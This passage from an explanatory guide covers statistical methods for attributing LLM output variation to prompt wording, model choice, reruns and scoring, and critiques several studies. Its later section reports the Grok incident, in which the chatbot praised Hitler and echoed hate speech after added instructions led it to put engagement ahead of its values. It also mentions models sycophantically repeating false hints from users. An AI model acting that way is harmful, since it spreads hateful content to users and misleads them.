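Haase and colleagues calculated the 95% interval for the prompt's share of the variance in originality, 35.8% to 37.1%, by resampling runs within each pairing of prompt and model. They kept the same ten prompts and 12 models throughout, so this narrow interval gives little indication of what the share would be with another ten prompts. "Model" also includes each provider's default settings, system prompt and servers, so some of the model's 40.9% share may have nothing to do with the weights. The run share for originality is probably low partly because each response's score is already an average over about 48 ideas. The study asked about only one object, so it can't show how much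 the results depend on the question.

*Brittlebench* has many questions but only one run per cell, so chance may account for part of each prompt share it reports. Romanou and colleagues made 15 kinds of change to six multiple-choice benchmarks, including typos, extra spaces, added quotation marks and paraphrases. The prompt share was about half for most of the open-weight models and more than about 25% for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

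The drop in accuracy depended heavily on the kind of change. For Claude Opus 4.5, the most damaging word-level change lowered average accuracy by 6.5 points, and the most damaging paraphrase lowered it by 0.4. For GPT-5, the figures were 9.3 and 5.7. The typo test was severe, since each word had a 50% chance of getting a typo by default. A language model judged nearly all the altered questions to be still answerable, but few prompt writers make that many mistakes. The results are more relevant to a company whose users type carelessly than to one choosing between two carefully written system prompts.

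A single change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. That figure counts any swap, and some of the models had similar scores, so a rerun might also have changed some rankings. One run can't show how many. The rank correlations, which equal 1 when the order stays the same, are more informative. In tests without worked examples, they were between 0.87 and 0.91 when the researchers split words or put spaces around punctuation, but only 0.63 to 0.67 when they padded the prompt with quotation marks or newlines.

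Messing's analysis of MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, seems to contradict *Brittlebench*. He tested three models on 200 questions with four prompt variants, three temperatures and eight runs. The three terms involving the prompt made up only 2.7% of the variance, or 6.1% on the log-odds scale, while differences between questions made up about 80%. Average accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across the four prompts.

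These are shares of the variance of the average score, so the item × prompt term has already been divided by the number of items times the number of prompts. Rewording could change many individual answers and still produce a small share, as long as the gains and losses roughly canceled out. Messing's prompts also differed less than the typos and padding in *Brittlebench*. (On the AILuminate safety benchmark, by contrast, terms involving the grader dominated.)

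His analysis also shows that the best use of a limited number of model calls depends on the study's goal. For estimating average accuracy on MMLU, running every question three times with one prompt gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the same number of calls for more questions and then more prompts. Someone investigating why a model fails one question needs to run that question repeatedly with the same prompt.

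Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the newest model with separate estimates of the variation from prompt wording and from reruns. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) gave it and 11 other models ten questions without right answers from surveys of human values. For each pair of model and question, they added the standard deviation across ten reruns to the standard deviation across 30 wordings, then divided the sum by the standard deviation between models. The result exceeded 1 for 49 of 117 pairs, so the combined noise in those pairs was larger than the typical difference between models.

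That count is probably somewhat too high, because the variances of independent sources of noise add, not their standard deviations. Two standard deviations of 0.6 combine to 0.85, while adding them directly gives 1.2. Nguyen and Ahmad chose addition as an upper bound. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, they used deterministic settings and measured no variation between reruns, so its figures leave out the randomness that users would normally see.

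### Is prompt sensitivity a scoring artifact?

Some of the variance that these studies attribute to prompts may come from the grader. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that this explains much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier work. Many benchmarks use rigid scoring rules that either look for an answer in an exact format or ignore what the model writes and compare the probabilities it gives to the answer options. A change of prompt template can then lower the score even if the model still gives the right answer in other words.

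Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of the model Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% under rigid scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged whether each written answer matched the correct one, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points under the judge. With 12 templates, a range that wide would require a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points, so 1.7 may be the intended figure.)

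Rankings also became more stable. For the four open-weight models on ARC-Challenge, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50, so the order of those models still depended heavily on the template. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, the rule-based scorer could recognize equivalent expressions, and replacing it with a language model judge made almost no difference, so a language model is not the only way to fix the problem.

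The same effect appears in Messing's data. He left out a fifth MMLU prompt because it didn't tell the models to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off before they reached an answer. If he had included the prompt and counted those responses as wrong, the prompt's share of the variance would have risen from 2.7% to 70%.

*Brittlebench* may have a similar problem, since its scorer accepts only an option inside a required answer tag. In tests with worked examples, putting quotation marks around the prompt lowered the average accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 33% to 11%. Random guessing among four or five options would score 20% to 25%, which suggests that many of the model's answers were missing or in the wrong format.

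But the scoring argument doesn't explain away prompt sensitivity. The best evidence of this comes from Hua and colleagues' check of their judge. Human annotators marked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Only 73% of the questions received the same verdict under every template, and on GPQA Diamond only 52% did. The standard deviation of average accuracy misses most of these changes because it measures the prompt term of the mixed model but little of the item × prompt term.

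These human verdicts can be put on the same scale as *Brittlebench*. Hua and colleagues report agreement between templates as Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when all the verdicts on each question agree and 0 when agreement is no better than chance. For right-or-wrong verdicts under 12 templates, the *Brittlebench* prompt share equals (1 − kappa) × 11/12. The six benchmarks have kappas of 0.67 to 0.79, which give prompt shares of 19% to 30%. Wording therefore appears to matter less than the "half" reported for open-weight models, but more than a standard deviation of 0.5 points suggests. These shares are upper bounds, because Hua and colleagues also ran each template only once, with greedy decoding.

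Whether a badly formatted answer counts as a failure depends on how it is used. If the company's staff read the answers, a correct one without the requested letter does little harm, and counting it as wrong exaggerates the effect of the prompt. It is a real failure if a program rejects anything but a letter, because the customer then gets nothing. In *Brittlebench*'s programming tests, models sometimes copied split words from the prompt into their code, which then wouldn't run, even though a lenient judge might recognize the intended logic.

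## Classifying failures by prompt sensitivity and model variability

Shares of variance describe a whole table of results, but someone with a failing product usually wants a verdict on what to change. Anh-Hoang and colleagues turn the failure rates from a crossed design into such a verdict, using two main scores. Prompt Sensitivity (PS) measures how much one model's failure rate moves as the prompt changes. Model Variability (MV) measures how much the failure rate for one prompt moves as the model changes. With f(m, p) as the failure rate of model m with prompt p, the formulas are

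PS(m) = average over prompts of | f(m, p) − model m's average |

MV(p) = average over models of | f(m, p) − prompt p's average |

The Joint Attribution Score (JAS) is supposed to show whether a prompt and a model make each other worse:

JAS = average over all cells of [f(m, p) − model m's average] × [f(m, p) − prompt p's average] / (σ_P × σ_M)

Here σ_P and σ_M are the standard deviations of the failure rates across prompts and across models. The classification uses only PS and MV. Each score is high if it is above the median for the models tested and low if it is below, which gives four categories.

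| | MV below the median | MV above the median |
|---|---|---|
| PS above the median | Prompt-dominant | Mixed-origin |
| PS below the median | Unclassified (noise) | Model-dominant |

### Five models and five kinds of prompt

Anh-Hoang and colleagues tried the framework on five open models of up to 67 billion parameters. They took 100 examples from each of three datasets, including TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. They gave every model each example in five forms: the question alone, the question after two or three worked examples, the question with an instruction to be concise and correct, a chain-of-thought prompt (which asks for step-by-step reasoning), and a "vague or misleading" prompt. They repeated everything with three random seeds at a temperature of 0.7.

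Vague prompts produced hallucinations 38.3% of the time and chain-of-thought prompts 18.1%. The scores for the models were as follows.

| Model | Hallucination rate | PS | MV | Category assigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 13B | 31.3% | 0.091 | 0.045 | Prompt-dominant |
| Mistral 7B | 25.8% | 0.078 | 0.053 | Mixed-origin |
| DeepSeek 67B | 23.2% | 0.060 | 0.080 | Model-dominant |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 28.4% | 0.083 | 0.062 | Mixed-origin |
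| Gwen | 26.7% | 0.079 | 0.057 | Mixed-origin |

The protocol is simple enough for any team to copy, and PS is easy to interpret. LLaMA 2's score of 0.091 means that its failure rate with a given kind of prompt differed from its overall mean by about 9 percentage points on average. The categories are also explicitly defined, so other people can check the classifications.

The idea is less new than the paper claims. *POSIX* (2024) had already defined an index of prompt sensitivity, based on how much a response's likelihood changes when a prompt with the same intent replaces the original. That index covers prompt sensitivity in general, so PS may still be the first such measure made for hallucinations. *Attributive Reasoning for Hallucination Diagnosis of Large Language Models* had also proposed a framework for tracing hallucinations to their origins, using signals from inside the model.

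Some of the published numbers are inconsistent. LLaMA 2's PS is 9.1 points, but the standard deviation of its hallucination rate across the same prompts and seeds is at most 7 points on any dataset. These figures conflict because an average distance from the mean can never exceed the standard deviation of the same numbers. LLaMA 2's hallucination rate on TruthfulQA is 27.8% in one table and 31.2% in a later one. The later table also includes results for GPT-4, which the limitations section lists as a model the team did not evaluate. The exact scores therefore deserve little weight, though the method can still be judged on its own.

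### Whose variability?

In the company's example, model A fails 40 times per 100 with prompt P and 10 times per 100 with prompt Q. Each rate is 15 away from their average, so A's PS is 0.15. Model B's rates are 12 and 8, so its PS is 0.02. The choice between P and Q therefore matters much more for A than for B.

MV, by contrast, is calculated for each prompt across all the models, so the formula gives no value for model A alone. For prompt P, the two models' rates are each 14 percentage points from their average of 26%, so MV is 0.14. For prompt Q, MV is 0.01. Averaging over the two prompts gives the same value, 0.075, for both models. But Anh-Hoang and colleagues list a different MV for each model and use it to classify that model.

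Model variability (MV) may measure each model's distance from the average of all the models. In that case, a high MV would mean only that a model is unusual, and it could be unusually good. DeepSeek has the highest MV and the lowest hallucination rate of the five models. It may have been labeled "model-dominant", which is supposed to indicate a weakness in the model, partly because it hallucinates less than the others. A high MV also doesn't rule out the prompt as a cause, since switching from prompt P to prompt Q nearly closes the gap between models A and B.

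### The joint score cannot be negative

According to Anh-Hoang and colleagues, a positive JAS means that some pairings of prompt and model produce more hallucinations than the separate effects would predict. A little algebra shows that the sign can't carry this information. As before, each failure rate is the sum of the overall mean μ, a model effect a, a prompt effect b and an interaction c. In a full table, a averages zero over the models, b averages zero over the prompts, and c averages zero along every row and every column. Model m's average is therefore μ + a(m), and prompt p's average is μ + b(p). Subtracting these from f(m, p) gives the two brackets in the JAS formula, whose product is

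(b + c) × (a + c) = ab + bc + ac + c²

The first three terms average zero over the table. The average of ab is the average of a times the average of b, and both are zero. For any one prompt, b is constant while c averages zero over the models, so bc averages zero too, and the same argument works for ac with models and prompts swapped. That leaves

JAS = average of c² / (σ_P × σ_M)

JAS is never negative because it uses the square of c. In the company's table, c is either 6.5 or −6.5 in every cell and the standard deviations are 8.5 and 7.5, so JAS is 6.5² / (8.5 × 7.5) = 42.25 / 63.75 = 0.66. A second invented table has the same model and prompt effects but the opposite interaction.

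| Failures per 100 runs | Prompt P | Prompt Q |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 37 | 33 |
| Model B | 35 | 5 |

A with P has 37 failures, fewer than the 43.5 predicted by adding the separate effects of the worse model and the worse prompt, but JAS is still 0.66. The ordinary two-by-two measure of interaction does distinguish the tables, at +26 for the first and −26 for the second.

JAS is also undefined when all the variation in failures comes from the interaction between model and prompt. If model A fails 40 times with prompt P and 10 times with prompt Q, while model B fails 10 times with P and 40 times with Q, both models average 25 failures and so do both prompts. Both standard deviations are zero, so the formula divides by zero.

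The paper cites a JAS of 0.12 for LLaMA 2 with ambiguous prompts as evidence that the model and the prompts made each other worse. But the JAS formula averages over all models and prompts, so it doesn't give a separate value for LLaMA 2. Averaging over only one model's cells would give each model its own score, which could be negative (in the company's table, model A would score 1.53 and model B −0.20). But these scores mostly reflect whether that model reacts to the prompt more strongly than the others do.

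Two other formulas in the paper fail similar checks. One approximates a pairing's failure rate by multiplying the prompt's average by the model's average. For A with P, that gives 0.26 × 0.25, or 6.5%, but the true rate is 40%. The other formula is a weighted sum of the prompt's average, the model's average and the pairing's own failure rate, and a large weight on the pairing's own rate is meant to indicate interaction. But a weight of one on that rate and zero on the averages fits every table, including those with no interaction.

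Anh-Hoang and colleagues also describe a Bayesian hierarchical model that adds up model, prompt and interaction effects on the log-odds scale. This approach is much sounder because it allows interactions of either sign and gives a range of uncertainty for each effect. However, they assign their categories using prompt sensitivity (PS) and model variability (MV).

### Medians as cutoffs

Anh-Hoang and colleagues chose medians to avoid arbitrary boundaries. But a median divides any set of models into a higher and a lower half (apart from ties), however similar the models are. If every PS value in their table were a hundred times smaller, the same models would still count as highly sensitive to prompts.

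A model's category also depends on which other models are in the study. The PS cutoff is 0.079, so OpenChat, at 0.083, counts as high. Adding three models with scores above 0.091 would raise the cutoff to 0.087, and OpenChat would then count as low.

Mistral should be unclassified under the rule, but the paper lists it as mixed-origin. Its PS of 0.078 is below the cutoff of 0.079, and its MV of 0.053 is below the cutoff of 0.057. The discussion describes mixed-origin models as having "moderate" scores, which isn't one of the four definitions. Gwen's scores equal the two medians, so its category depends on how the rule treats ties.

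The margins are also tiny. Mistral misses the PS cutoff by 0.001, and the standard deviation of its score appears to be 0.007, so another set of runs could easily move it across the cutoff. An investigator would do better to set the cutoff in advance, at the smallest difference that would justify changing the prompt or the model.

### An error that everyone makes

Suppose every model, with every prompt, answers that swallowed chewing gum stays in the stomach for seven years. All the failure rates are 100%, so PS and MV are both zero, and the framework classifies the error as noise even though it happens every time.

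The paper also gives two rules of thumb. An error that persists through every rewording suggests a problem with the model, and an error that is consistent across models suggests a problem with the prompt. The chewing gum error meets both conditions, so the same data lead to three different verdicts. The second rule doesn't account for the possibility that the models learned the same myth from similar training text.

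Chance tends to raise the scores. Suppose a model fails 27% of the time whatever the prompt, and an investigator runs each of five prompts 100 times. The observed rates will differ by luck, so PS will average about 0.03, approaching zero only as the number of runs grows. Two low scores are therefore better evidence of a stable failure rate than of random sampling.

The paper's examples show how hard the rules are to apply. In the chewing gum example, LLaMA 2 often repeated the myth while DeepSeek answered correctly. Under the rule about models, this would be a LLaMA 2 error, but Anh-Hoang and colleagues call it prompt-induced. They classify DeepSeek's claim that Pluto is the largest planet as a model-internal error, but it went away when the prompt included worked examples, so under the rule about prompts it would be a prompt error.

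Errors that persist when the prompt is reworded are common. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) tested 16 models on eight benchmarks and classified each question by how often two randomly chosen prompts led to the same answer. They called a question "prompt-agnostic" if the answers matched at least 80% of the time. Most errors on TruthfulQA were on such questions, and they put these "prompt-agnostic errors" in a separate category from randomness.

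Errors that are not very sensitive to the prompt can also follow a clear pattern. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) examines how often models invent authors for academic works. In a sample of 1,004 items, DeepSeek-R1's average hallucination rate barely changed across three wordings of the prompt, and under all three it was higher for works with fewer citations. If other models had similar rates, the framework would classify these errors as noise, even though the citation count helps to predict them.

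### What the average hides

PS compares average failure rates, so it misses changes that cancel out. Ganesh and colleagues changed only the order of the options in Med-HALT, a set of medical multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 13B Chat's accuracy stayed near 35%, with a standard deviation of less than half a percentage point, so its PS would be below 0.005. Yet the model chose a different answer under at least one ordering for about 60% of the questions.

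On the same benchmark, Llama 3 8B Instruct had nearly the same accuracy and an equally steady average, but changed its answer on only 31% of the questions. PS would not distinguish between the two models. But if a user asked one medical question, the first model's answer would be much more likely to depend on the order of the options.

The 60% figure includes every question with at least one deviating answer, so it can only grow as the researchers add prompts. It also includes switches from one wrong answer to another. The researchers compared the probabilities of the options instead of having the models write answers, and Hua and colleagues showed that this method can exaggerate sensitivity. Comparing probabilities involves no random sampling, however, so chance differences between runs can't explain the changes.

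Ganesh and colleagues also interpret prompt sensitivity differently from Anh-Hoang and colleagues, who would take a high PS as evidence that the prompt is at fault. If the answer changes with the order of the options, Ganesh and colleagues infer that the model may be guessing, and they call the result randomness whether or not the original answer was correct. A model that doesn't know the answer may just guess again when the options are reordered.

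Search can also make answers sensitive to wording, because different paraphrases can retrieve different documents. When Ganesh and colleagues added a step that retrieved Wikipedia text, hallucinations became less common overall, but many errors that had been consistent began to vary with the wording. The retrieved documents differed more across paraphrases for questions with unstable answers. A high PS in such a system may call for a better search step rather than a clearer question.

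### Vague, or misleading?

The published examples suggest that the difference between 38.3% and 18.1% is weaker evidence for clear prompts than it looks. For a question about the capital of Switzerland, the "vague or misleading" prompt has the user say that they think it is Geneva, which is specific but false. The chain-of-thought example, as printed, works through the reasoning and ends by stating that the capital is Bern. If the other prompts resembled these, part of the 20-point gap came from comparing prompts that gave a wrong hint with prompts that gave the right answer.

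A false hint in the prompt can also cause errors. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier findings that language models repeat or amplify mistakes in their prompts. Researchers have linked this to anchoring (relying too heavily on information in the prompt) and sycophancy (going along with what the user assumes). Adding detail to the question might not help with either if the false hint remains.

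Anh-Hoang and colleagues offer a more careful definition of vagueness. A prompt gets one point for each of six features: a role for the model, an output format, units or numeric ranges, a time limit, a policy on sources, and instructions for handling uncertainty. A prompt with two points or fewer is vague, and one with five or more is specific. Their plain question, "What is the capital of Switzerland?", scores zero and so counts as vague, although its meaning is clear.

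Their specific version of that question also tells the model to answer "UNKNOWN" if it is unsure. This could lower the hallucination rate by making the model decline more often, without improving the answers it does give. The specific version also adds a role, a format and a cutoff date, so a lower failure rate would not show which change helped.

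## Editing the prompt and comparing with a neutral edit

An investigator can find out which change to a prompt helped by making one change at a time. Suppose the company suspects a line in prompt P that tells the model to answer in one sentence. It deletes the line, runs both versions on the same items with the same model and settings, and compares the results. This method, called counterfactual prompting, measures how the outputs change after a targeted edit, which is one meant to alter only the suspected feature.

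Researchers often use the method to look for bias. To test whether a patient's gender affects a model's diagnoses, they can swap "he" for "she" and "male" for "female" throughout a case description and count the diagnoses that change. Yang, Levy and colleagues did this in *Compared to What?* (2026) with 919 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, after removing those where gender was medically relevant. A model with 8 billion parameters changed its answer to 14.9% of the questions.

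That result may not be evidence of gender bias, because the model also changed its answer to 14.1% of the questions after an edit that left the gender alone. This edit reworded part of one sentence in each question and changed about as much text.

### Every edit changes several things

A prompt can convey a patient's gender through a pronoun, a name, a title or the word "female". Any edit to the gender also changes the wording, and the model may be reacting to the wording. Epidemiologists call a combined change like this a compound treatment. "The effect of gender", like the effect of "a clearer prompt", has a single value only if every version of the edit would affect the answer equally, an assumption called treatment variation irrelevance. The experiments with paraphrases and typos give good reason to doubt that assumption for language models.

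Epidemiologists deal with the problem in three ways. They define the treatment so narrowly that its versions no longer differ in effect, try several versions and check that the effect is stable, or estimate an average over the versions. Yang and colleagues take the averaging approach and test whether the targeted edits change the outputs more, on average, than neutral edits of the same size, which should not affect the answer.

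The company can skip the neutral edit if it only wants to know whether to delete its line. The effect of deleting those exact words is well defined, and the company can measure it with enough runs. But it may go wrong in explaining the result, for example by telling other teams that asking for short answers causes errors. Those teams will word the request differently, and the effect may not carry over.

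### Matching the size of the edit

The main neutral edit in *Compared to What?* is a paraphrase that changes the same share of tokens as the targeted edit. This share is the smallest number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one version into the other, divided by the length of the original. GPT-5.2 writes paraphrases, with feedback after each attempt, until one comes within half a percentage point of the targeted edit's share. If 50 attempts fail, the paper uses the closest paraphrase that doesn't exceed that share.

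In one of their texts, a 58-token question about aching arms, the gender swap and the matching paraphrase each changed only one token. The paraphrase turned a "somewhat intense" ache into a "fairly intense" one.

The neutral edit should be about as large as the edit being tested, because larger paraphrases change more answers. Yang and colleagues asked a small Llama model whether patients could manage their problem at home. Its answer changed in 6% of cases when a paraphrase altered 5% of the tokens, and in 14% when it altered 60%. Comparing edits of different sizes would therefore make the larger one look more damaging, so a one-word gender swap would look harmless next to a thorough rewrite.

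The researchers also tried a simpler neutral edit, which puts a fixed, irrelevant sentence before the text. For the medical cases, the sentence was "A family member came with me to the appointment." This edit is easy to apply to any prompt, but its length stays the same however large the targeted edit is.

### Measuring the change

The simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of items whose answer changes. It doesn't count shifts in probability that leave the most likely answer unchanged.

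Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) captures those smaller shifts. For each item, let r(k) be the probability of answer option k with the original prompt, s(k) its probability with the edited prompt, and t(k) the average of the two. Then

JSD = ½ × [sum over k of r(k) × log₂(r(k)/t(k))] + ½ × [sum over k of s(k) × log₂(s(k)/t(k))]

JSD is 0 if the edit leaves the probabilities unchanged and 1 if the two prompts lead to entirely different options. The table compares JSD with the flip rate for two invented yes-or-no questions, assuming the model gives the more probable answer.

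| Probability of "yes" before the edit | After the edit | Does the answer flip? | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85% | No | 0.021 |
| 55% | 45% | Yes | 0.007 |

Both probabilities fall by 10 points. The flip rate registers only the second question, although its JSD is a third as large.

To compare the targeted edit with the neutral one, the investigator calculates a difference for each item i:

D(i) = JSD between original and targeted edit − JSD between original and neutral edit

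If the targeted edit has no more effect than the neutral one, D averages zero or less. With N items, a paired t-test divides the average of D by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of D divided by √N. Pairing by item removes much of the variation between items, as it does in comparisons between two models.

A flip rate has only one value for the whole set of items, so Yang and colleagues use bootstrapping to test the difference between the targeted and neutral flip rates. They draw N items at random with replacement, keeping each item's targeted and neutral results together, and calculate the difference. They repeat this 1,000 times, and the p-value is the share of samples in which the targeted edit flipped no more answers than the neutral one.

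In simulations, JSD detected moderate effects that the flip rate nearly always missed. Its advantage was greatest when a model gave the same answer in almost every case. One model answered "yes" in 99 of 100 cases, so even a real shift in its probabilities would rarely have changed an answer.

### What survives the comparison

On MedQA, the 8-billion-parameter model's flip rates of 14.9% and 14.1% are statistically indistinguishable (p = 0.27). A 70-billion-parameter model changed fewer answers after both edits but showed a small difference between them, with 7.4% flipping after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase (p = 0.04). So gender itself may well have affected the larger model's answers, though far less than the 7.4% alone would suggest.

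A larger test used MedPerturb, a dataset of 100 descriptions of patients' problems. Its creators had reported that changes in gender and writing style influenced language models more than human experts. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with two Llama models and three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient could manage at home, whether they needed to visit a clinic or emergency department, and whether they needed resources such as laboratory tests. The four targeted edits swapped the patient's gender, removed it, added uncertain phrases such as "I think", or added colorful language such as exclamations.

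With five measures of change, there were 120 tests against the matched paraphrases. Only 5 were significant after a correction for multiple testing, and all 5 were tests of the colorful language edit on the smaller model. On the question about managing at home, the share of answers that flipped was 17 percentage points higher with that edit than with the paraphrases. The gender edits produced no significant results for either model. Models may still be more easily swayed than doctors, as the original study found, but this result undermines the explanation that they are reacting to gender in particular.

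Comparing each edit only with repeated runs of the original prompt would have led to a very different conclusion. The researchers drew ten answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.7 and tested whether each edit changed the answers more than rerunning did. Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 passed, but 12 of those then failed against the paraphrases on all five measures. Some of that drop may be because the paraphrase test uses different statistics and is stricter. Even so, reruns can show at most that an edit changed the answers, not that its meaning was responsible.

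An overly strict test would also produce many null results, so Yang and colleagues checked theirs with the question "Is this patient male?", whose answer had to depend on gender. Swapping the gender flipped 87% of the smaller model's answers, 84 percentage points more than the paraphrase did. When they instead made the patient one year older, four of the five measures showed no significant effect on that model, and the fifth was borderline.

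### Effects with a direction

JSD and the flip rate measure how far answers move but not which way. If the investigator suspects a particular direction, a regression can be much more sensitive. Yang and colleagues used one on Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies, to test whether models associate men with being professors and women with being nurses. They showed two Qwen models a biography, asked which of the two jobs the person had, and recorded the log-odds of "professor" (the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of "nurse"). They then fitted

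Δ(i) = β × d(i) + error

Here Δ(i) is the log-odds after the gender swap minus the log-odds after the neutral edit. The direction d(i) is +1 for a swap from male to female and −1 for a swap from female to male. Because d² is always 1, the least-squares estimate of β is the average of d(i) × Δ(i). Averaging tends to cancel wording effects that raise the log-odds for some biographies and lower them for others, but it preserves a consistent shift toward "nurse" for women.

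With 4,472 biographies, β was −0.52 for the smaller model and −0.49 for the larger one, so changing a biography's gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about half a unit, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 38%. But most biographies were far from 50%, and the larger model's flip rate was only 0.7 percentage points higher after a gender swap than after a paraphrase, so someone looking only at flips might have called it unbiased. On a separate set of 1,724 biographies, the smaller model's excess flip rate was no longer significant, but its β was still −0.55.

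The regression can't separate gender from the words that express it. A swap to female always introduces female words, so any consistent effect of those particular words would not cancel out.

Direction also matters when interpreting a null result from DiscrimEval, a set of 70 scenarios in which a model decides whether to approve something for a person. Yang and colleagues replaced the original profile, a 60-year-old white man, with 14 others. Making the person Black raised the larger Llama model's log-odds of "yes" by an average of 1.00, twice the shift in the biographies. Yet none of the 14 profiles differed significantly from the matched paraphrases on any measure.

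The tests behind that result ignored the direction of changes in the answers and had only 70 scenarios each. If changing the race moved most answers the same way, and paraphrasing moved individual answers just as far without favoring anyone, the tests could miss the difference. So the null result is weak evidence that the model treats the profiles alike.

### What a null result leaves open

A feature may affect a model's answers even if editing it doesn't flip significantly more of them than a paraphrase does. The p-value for the smaller MedQA model implies a standard error of a little over one percentage point, so the data are compatible with a gender swap flipping about 3 percentage points more answers than a paraphrase.

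An unsigned measure can also hide a substantial effect. Suppose wording shifts an item's log-odds by a random amount, and gender independently shifts them by a random amount with half the spread. The variances add, so the gender swap's total spread is √(1 + 0.25) ≈ 1.12 times the spread due to wording alone, and a 12% increase is easy to miss with 100 items. For the same reason, subtracting the paraphrase's flip rate from the gender swap's does not give the share of answers that depended on gender.

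An edit meant to be neutral may still change the prompt's meaning. In a medical case, rewording a symptom can make it sound more serious or the patient less reliable. The targeted edit then has to change the model's output more to stand out from the neutral one, so a real effect is more likely to go undetected.

Large edits are hard to match with neutral paraphrases. When the targeted edit changed more than 20% of the tokens, only 43 of 196 paraphrases came within half a point of the target, and the rest fell short by 27 points on average. The uncertain and colorful edits typically changed more than half of the tokens. A neutral edit that is too small makes the targeted edit's effect look larger, so the surviving effects of colorful language may be slightly inflated. Yang and colleagues doubt that this explains those effects, because half of the colorful paraphrases reached at least 97% of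 their target.

JSD also requires the probabilities of the answer options. Some commercial models, including Claude, don't provide them, and a free-form answer has no fixed list of options. In either case, the company can compare failure rates instead. It could delete the suspected line from prompt P, make 19 neutral edits of similar size elsewhere in the prompt, and run all 20 versions equally often on the same items. If the line is no different from the rest of the wording, its deletion has a 1 in 20 chance of giving the lowest failure rate, barring ties. This takes far more runs than a single comparison, but it shows how much neutral edits alone change the failure rate.

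### Poor wording or missing information

A neutral edit changes the wording of a prompt but keeps the information the same. *Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used this distinction between wording and information to investigate why beginners struggle to get working code from language models. Teachers and students had often blamed a poor grasp of technical vocabulary, but students might instead have been leaving out information the model needed.

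The data were 1,749 prompts written by 80 students who had each taken one programming course. Each student saw a few examples of what a function should return, described the function in words, and had a model write the code. If the code failed the tests, the student could revise the description. One task was to calculate a grocery bill with tax. One student's first description covered the arithmetic, but the code failed. The second description added that the result should have no more than two decimal places, and the code passed.

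To test the effect of vocabulary, Lucchetti and colleagues marked every reference to 12 programming concepts in 953 of the prompts. They then replaced the terms for one concept at a time, such as changing "integers" to "whole numbers", and estimated pass rates from samples of 200 programs. They tested 65 substitutes on three models, with at least two for each group of terms. Using several substitutes let them check whether a finding held across versions, which helps address the problem of compound treatments.

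Replacing students' unconventional terms with standard ones did not reliably improve results. Some changes in the other direction lowered the pass rate on all three models, including calling a list a "set" and asking the function to "print" or "display" a result instead of returning it. These substitutes arguably change the information as well as the style, since a set is a different data type from a list and printing a value is a different operation from returning it.

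To study the effect of the information in a prompt, programming teachers listed the "clues" that each task required, such as the need to round the bill, and checked which ones students had included across 290 sequences of attempts. Final prompts that contained every clue succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 29% for those missing at least one. The gap persisted when newer models received the same final prompts.

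| Model | Pass rate with all clues | Pass rate with clues missing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 46% |

Students often failed to notice what was missing from their prompts. Some revised a prompt and got the same wrong results as before. Of the prompt sequences where this happened, 30% eventually succeeded, compared with 72% of the others. Two thirds of the edits made during these repeats only reworded, expanded or trimmed clues already in the prompt.

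The evidence about information is weaker than the evidence about vocabulary, because the researchers changed the vocabulary themselves but only observed which clues students had included. Students who included every clue may also have written better prompts in other ways. The teachers drew up the lists of clues partly from what successful prompts contained, so some of the association between clues and success was built in. A direct test would compare adding the missing clue to failing prompts with a neutral edit that adds an equally long sentence containing no new information.

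Lucchetti and colleagues found that 43% of the edits that produced a correct program added no new clue. This figure does not support their statement that rephrasing without a new clue succeeds less than half the time, because it leaves out the edits that failed. About a quarter of the successful edits without a new clue were trivial, and some may have worked only because the model happened to write a different program on the next run.

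### Which line made Grok do it?

Companies can also use targeted edits to investigate an incident. On 8 July 2025, Grok, a chatbot that replies to posts on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Its developer, xAI (2025), said a software update the night before had added obsolete instructions to the chatbot's prompt. The update was live for 16 hours before the company switched the chatbot off.

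xAI looked for the responsible lines through what it called "multiple ablations and experiments". An ablation removes one part of a system to see what changes. Out of 11 added instructions, the company singled out three. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and the last to reply "just like a human" and "keep it engaging". According to the statement, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length, these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and to echo hate speech already in the thread.

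This kind of test is much better than reading a prompt and guessing. According to PolitiFact, xAI had added a line to Grok's public system prompt days before the incident, telling it not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Many people thought this line was the cause, and xAI removed it on the day of the incident, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). But it is not among the three lines that xAI identified, or even among the 11 added instructions. Comparing Grok's behavior before and after the removal would not have shown whether the line was the cause either, because xAI replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 within a day, on 9 July.

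If offensive replies become rarer when xAI removes a line and keeps the model, the threads and the other instructions the same, that line contributed to them in that setting. xAI's statement gives no failure rates, numbers of runs or neutral edits, so it is impossible to judge from it how much the line contributed. Deleting any line also shortens the prompt and brings other lines closer together, so a good control would have been to delete one of the harmless added instructions, such as the one to reply in the same language as the post.

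Removing lines one at a time can also mislead when their effects interact. The table shows two invented cases, each with two suspected lines, X and Y.

| Offensive replies per 100 | Both lines present | Only X removed | Only Y removed | Both removed |
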